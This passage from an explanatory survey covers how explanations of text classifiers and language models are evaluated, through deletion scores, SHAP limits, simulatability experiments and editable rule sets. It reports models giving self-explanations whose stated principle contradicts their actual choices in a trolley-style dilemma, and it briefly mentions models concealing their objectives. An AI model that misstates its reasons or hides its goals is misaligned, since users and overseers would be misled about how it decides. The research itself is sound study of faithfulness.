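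The developers' results give this some support. Removing a true claim about the input text from a description worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing false claims related to the text did more harm than removing unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the topic. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. These results only concern claims about the text, and nobody tested claims about the model's reasoning in this way.

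Šekrst and Geld use weight randomisation as a precedent for the broader requirement that a check be able to refute the explanation. Randomisation itself would probably not expose the fault they describe. New weights would produce new activations and therefore new descriptions, so the autoencoder would pass even if its descriptions of the model's reasoning were false.

Some researchers prefer to test an explanation by intervening on the model. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal feature for Texas. Replacing it with a feature for California changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have changed it. For an autoencoder, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing a doubtful clause in the explanation and checking whether the reconstructed activation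 changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives the clause no support. If it does, researchers can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model, and its behaviour can confirm or refute the clause.

Anthropic's researchers had already done something similar. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, and when they steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. They also advise readers to treat the descriptions as hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are hardest to find in the cases that matter most, such as when a model conceals its objectives.

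### What no score can recover

Some failures come from the form of the explanation, so a better test can't fix them. SHAP gives each word one number, based on the average change in the model's output when that word is added, across every possible order of adding the words. Suppose three programs each score the empty text −1 and "superb and fun" 3.

| Program | "superb" alone | "fun" alone | Both | SHAP value of each word | Label after deleting "superb" |
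|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 for each word | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | positive |
| Requires both words | −1 | −1 | 3 | 2 | negative |
| Requires either word | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | positive |

In the second program, for example, "superb" adds 0 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, which averages to 2. All three programs receive the same explanation. It is calculated correctly, but a reader can't tell from it whether deleting "superb" would change the label.

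Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a far more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which covers explainers that are both complete and linear. An explainer is complete if the numbers it assigns to the words add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a blank baseline, as Mariotti and colleagues note they do for integrated gradients. It is linear if its explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. For sufficiently flexible models, which include most neural networks, such explainers can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to changes in a feature. This is a worst-case result, so SHAP may still be informative about a particular sentiment classifier, but its mathematical guarantees are no substitute for changing the feature and running the model again.

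Explanations of mechanisms face a different limit. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits and algorithms that each passed the usual tests on the same tiny network. Passing those tests therefore can't show which explanation is right, and a researcher who stops after finding one that passes won't learn that there are others.

### What a pass allows one to claim

A comprehensiveness of 0.453 for "superb" means that deleting the word from this review causes this classifier's probability of "positive" to fall by 0.453. It doesn't follow that masking the word would have the same effect, that "superb" matters as much in other reviews, or that the program checks for it first.

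A good average score over many reviews is evidence that the explainer finds influential words better than chance, for this classifier and this way of removing words. The evidence is stronger if the result holds across several types of blank and several training runs, and if the classifier has learned to handle text with missing words. Sun likewise concludes that no single metric is enough across tasks.

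What a high score shows also depends on how the explainer found its words. Hase and colleagues' best method tries many sets of words and keeps the one with the best score, and even trying sets at random beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A high score for such a set accurately measures what those words do under removal, but it isn't a successful prediction, because the search used that score to choose the set. To test the explanation, someone would have to use it to predict something the search never used, such as what happens when "superb" becomes "dreadful", and then run the classifier to check.

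## Does an explanation help anyone predict the classifier or catch its errors?

An explanation can score well on automated word-deletion tests even if its reader learns nothing about the classifier. Simulatability tests measure what the reader learns. An observer, either a person or a language model, predicts the classifier's labels for some inputs, first without explanations and then with them. The score is the gain in accuracy.

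### People predicting a film-review classifier

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two such tests with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The first test, called forward simulation, had four steps:

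1. The student studied 16 examples, each with the correct label and the classifier's label.
2. The student predicted the classifier's labels for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. The student studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The student predicted the labels for the inputs from step 2 again.

In the second test, counterfactual simulation, students saw an input with its label and predicted the label of an altered version. They did this once without and once with an explanation of the original label.

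The film-review classifier was correct about 81% of the time, so a student could normally have predicted its output well by judging the reviews correctly. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing inputs on which the classifier was wrong half the time. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, although students in the forward test could also have improved because they saw the same examples twice.

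Before seeing the explanations, students correctly predicted 62.7% of the labels for film reviews and 70.7% for income. The table shows their gains in percentage points over both tests, with 95% margins of error.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| A similar known example | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
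| Edits leading to a version with another label | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
| All four combined | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

Only LIME on the income data made a statistically significant difference. That result needs some caution, because if no explanation had any effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. For film reviews, the margins of error are too wide to show that explanations are useless, since LIME's true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11.

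Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The ratings didn't noticeably predict whether the student would get the altered version right. For film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimate that accuracy differed by between −2.9 and +5.2 points when an explanation was rated 5 instead of 4.

One of their examples shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". When the opening became "A teary film" and two other words were changed, the label became negative. Across all kinds of explanation, only 7 of 13 predictions were correct. The anchor described what usually happens while "bittersweet" stays in the text, so it gave no information about a version without it. LIME did worse in a sense, because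 it gave all the words tiny weights, which suggested that no edit would matter much.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the students in the forward test with a trained program. After 16 training examples, the program predicted 94.2% of labels correctly with LIME and 82.3% without explanations, compared with 81.9% and 70.7% for people. After 100 examples, it reached 100% with LIME. But the program received an explanation of the same input whose label it had to predict, and LIME's numbers can reveal that label. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by explaining one set of examples and testing on another.

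### Predicting a language model from its own reasons

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so newer studies often use language models as observers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used them to test self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In one task, a language model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. An observer then reads about a second patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and predicts what the model will decide, both with and without the explanation for the first patient.

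The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. None of the datasets concerned sentiment or stance. Most pairs came from real records, which avoids the strange texts that automatic edits can produce. Five other language models served as observers.

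Because an observer that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the observer gains 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, a normalized gain of 30%. Normalized gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, depending on which model gave the explanations. The observers' accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Even perfect explanations would not have allowed a normalized gain of 100%, because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated a ceiling of 77.8% and measured a gain of 35.6%.

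Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma.

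### Is helping an observer predict the same as being faithful?

Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should reveal a model's decision criteria, and that knowing them should help someone predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Researchers can measure that improvement in prediction even when they can't observe the model's true reasoning directly. It also matters to users, who mainly want explanations so they can know how the model will treat similar cases.

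They also argue, on practical grounds, that tests that plant misleading hints or look for errors in reasoning reveal less as models improve, because better models fall for fewer hints and make fewer errors. But even an excellent model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes, so there will always be changes to predict.

These are good reasons to test prediction, but an explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. Mayne and colleagues themselves provide the best evidence of this. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, then measured the normalized gain again.

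| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another capable model could also give for that answer. The remaining advantage was small but consistent, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. It could also arise without such knowledge if the same training shapes both a model's answers and the reasons it tends to give.

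Of the four claims an explanation can make, a normalized gain supports the claim about prediction, but not those about causation or mechanism. A faithful explanation can still produce a gain of zero if the observer cannot use it, as with a printout of all the model's weights.

### Observers that ignore the explanation

An observer may also not need the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested language models as observers of several classifiers, including two trained on film reviews. On IMDB reviews, the observers' predictions matched the correct sentiment nearly 100% of the time, whatever examples or explanations they had received. They were apparently judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier. The classifier had mislabelled half of the sampled reviews, so an observer that always gave the correct label would predict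 the classifier's output only 50% of the time.

One remedy is to replace "positive" and "negative" with meaningless names such as "Class_1", so that the observer has to learn what they stand for. But Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations for revealing what the names mean. The best score went to a dummy explanation that told the observer which real class each name stood for and gave no information about how the classifier decides. They recommend including such a dummy in every test, along with more of the classifier's errors. Their observers were models with at most about 15 billion parameters and did no extended reasoning, so stronger ones might use explanations better.

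The form of the explanation also affects how much it helps prediction. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave GPT-5 mini an explanation of a model's answer to one question about a passage, then asked it to predict the model's answer to a second question. They did this for three models. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain, in percentage points |
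|---|---|
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Single words would probably do better for sentiment, because "superb" means much the same from one review to the next, whereas a word that answers one question about a passage may be irrelevant to another. Hong and Roth also found that much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning wasn't specific to the model that wrote it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2.

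### Rules that people could edit

If a classifier consists of rules, people can correct it directly as well as predict its output. In *Learning Explainable Linguistic Expressions with Neural Inductive Logic Programming for Sentence Classification*, Sen, Danilevsky and colleagues (2020) developed RuleNN, a neural network that learns rules in first-order logic, and used it to classify sentences from legal contracts. One rule, slightly simplified, labels a sentence as communication between the parties if it contains an action whose verb is "inform" or "transmit" and whose object is "notice", as in "Notices may be transmitted electronically".

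A parser first finds the actions in each sentence and who or what takes part in them. Another program then checks conditions such as the tense of the verb, or whether the object is in a hand-made word list. RuleNN has room for 50 rules, each with up to four slots for conditions. For each slot, it learns weights that add up to 1 across all the available conditions. It multiplies the weighted values to imitate "and", and takes the highest result to imitate "or". These operations let ordinary training gradually shift the weights towards useful conditions. Finally, a program extracts the combinations with high enough weights, which gave 188 rules for communication.

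In *HEIDL*, Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019) describe how four IBM data scientists reviewed those rules. For each rule, an interface showed its accuracy on the training data and a few examples of sentences it labelled correctly and incorrectly. The reviewers could keep, reject or edit each rule. Each reviewer spent about half an hour and ended up with five to eight rules. The researchers then tested the selections on contracts from other companies, which the reviewers hadn't seen.

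| Classifier | F-score |
|---|---|
| All 188 rules, with weights | 0.67 |
| Best rules chosen automatically, without weights | 0.41 |
| Rules from one reviewer, on average | 0.32 |
| Rules from two reviewers combined | 0.46 |
| Rules from three reviewers combined | 0.52 |
| Rules from all four reviewers combined | 0.55 |
| LSTM | 0.44 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize that the combined rules beat the LSTM, a neural network. But one reviewer's rules scored less than half as high as the full weighted set. Combining all four reviewers' rules recovered some of the lost accuracy, but it made the list longer and still didn't match the full set.

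Some of the edits were clearly useful. One rule required the verb to be in the future tense, and the reviewers removed that condition because a sentence in the present tense can also describe communication. This raised the rule's recall, the share of relevant sentences it finds, by 5%, with little effect on how often it was right. The change took effect immediately because the rules are the classifier, whereas editing a post-hoc explanation of a neural network doesn't change the network.

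The study shows that trained people could understand and improve individual rules. It didn't test whether they could predict the full classifier, or how many bad rules they would notice if someone planted them.

### Explanations that make people agree

In practice, people usually see a classifier's label and then decide for themselves. An explanation could help them reject a wrong label, or simply persuade them to accept the label. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with crowd workers who judged the sentiment of 50 beer or book reviews. The classifier labeled 84% of the reviews correctly, roughly as many as people did working alone, so each had a chance to correct the other's mistakes.

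Some workers saw only the classifier's label and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted words that LIME had identified as evidence for the label. On beer reviews, workers without help were 82% accurate, compared with 89% for those who saw the label and confidence and 88% for those who also saw the highlights. Adding the highlights made no statistically significant difference on beer reviews and brought no significant improvement on book reviews.

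For beer reviews, the highlights helped participants when the classifier was right and hurt them when it was wrong. A faithful explanation can easily have this effect. If a classifier mistakes a negative review for a positive one because of its cheerful opening, a faithful explanation highlights that opening, and a hurried reader may never reach the complaint at the end. In a sample of written comments, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 described using them to check the classifier's reasoning.

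Book reviews were an exception. When the classifier was wrong about a book review, workers with highlights were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on the classifier less. Each worker saw only eight mistakes, so the result could depend heavily on which reviews those were.

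The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both labels whenever the classifier had low confidence. This made workers less likely to accept those low-confidence labels but didn't significantly improve the workers' accuracy. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by a researcher also didn't significantly improve accuracy, though more workers called these explanations useful.

The only such experiment on stance covered here looked at what people read. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (Wu, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 203 people with strong opinions searched for information on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. Some saw ordinary results, some saw results labelled "against", "neutral" or "in favour", and some saw both the label and the words that had most influenced it.

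The researchers measured the variety of each person's clicks with the Shannon index, −Σ p · ln(p), where p is the share of clicks on each stance. The index is 0 if all the clicks are on one stance and about 1.10 if they are split evenly among the three. On pages with a balanced selection, the average was 0.24 without labels and between 0.55 and 0.63 with them. Highlighting the words had no detectable effect beyond that of the labels.

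Part of the increase may have come from people moving away from neutral pages, which filled the top four places in the balanced selection and got most of the clicks when there were no labels. The experiment also couldn't show whether explanations help people notice mistakes, because Wu and colleagues used only results that the classifier had labelled correctly.

### How much of a rule set can a person check?

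The number of rules matters most when someone wants to work out a label. Yang and colleagues' reviewers could judge each rule on its own because the finished rules were joined by "or", so any matching rule was enough to assign the label. But to find out why a sentence did not receive the label, they would have had to check every rule. Nobody can judge a rule on its own if it is weighted or part of an ordered list, such as Agiollo and colleagues' 369-rule program.

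A rule's vocabulary determines whether a person can check it at all. Anyone can see whether a sentence contains "transmit", but not whether it meets one of NeuroLogic's conditions about neurons. Conditions such as "the verb is in the communication list" fall in between. They keep rules short by moving the detail into the list, so a reviewer who reads five rules without their word lists has checked only part of the classifier.

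A rule such as "if the food was bad, then negative" would be even shorter, and closer to how people reason. But a neural network would usually have to extract "the food was bad" from the review first, as in the stance systems built on propositions. Rules about individual words avoid that step, but there can be thousands of them, as with Tsetlin machines.
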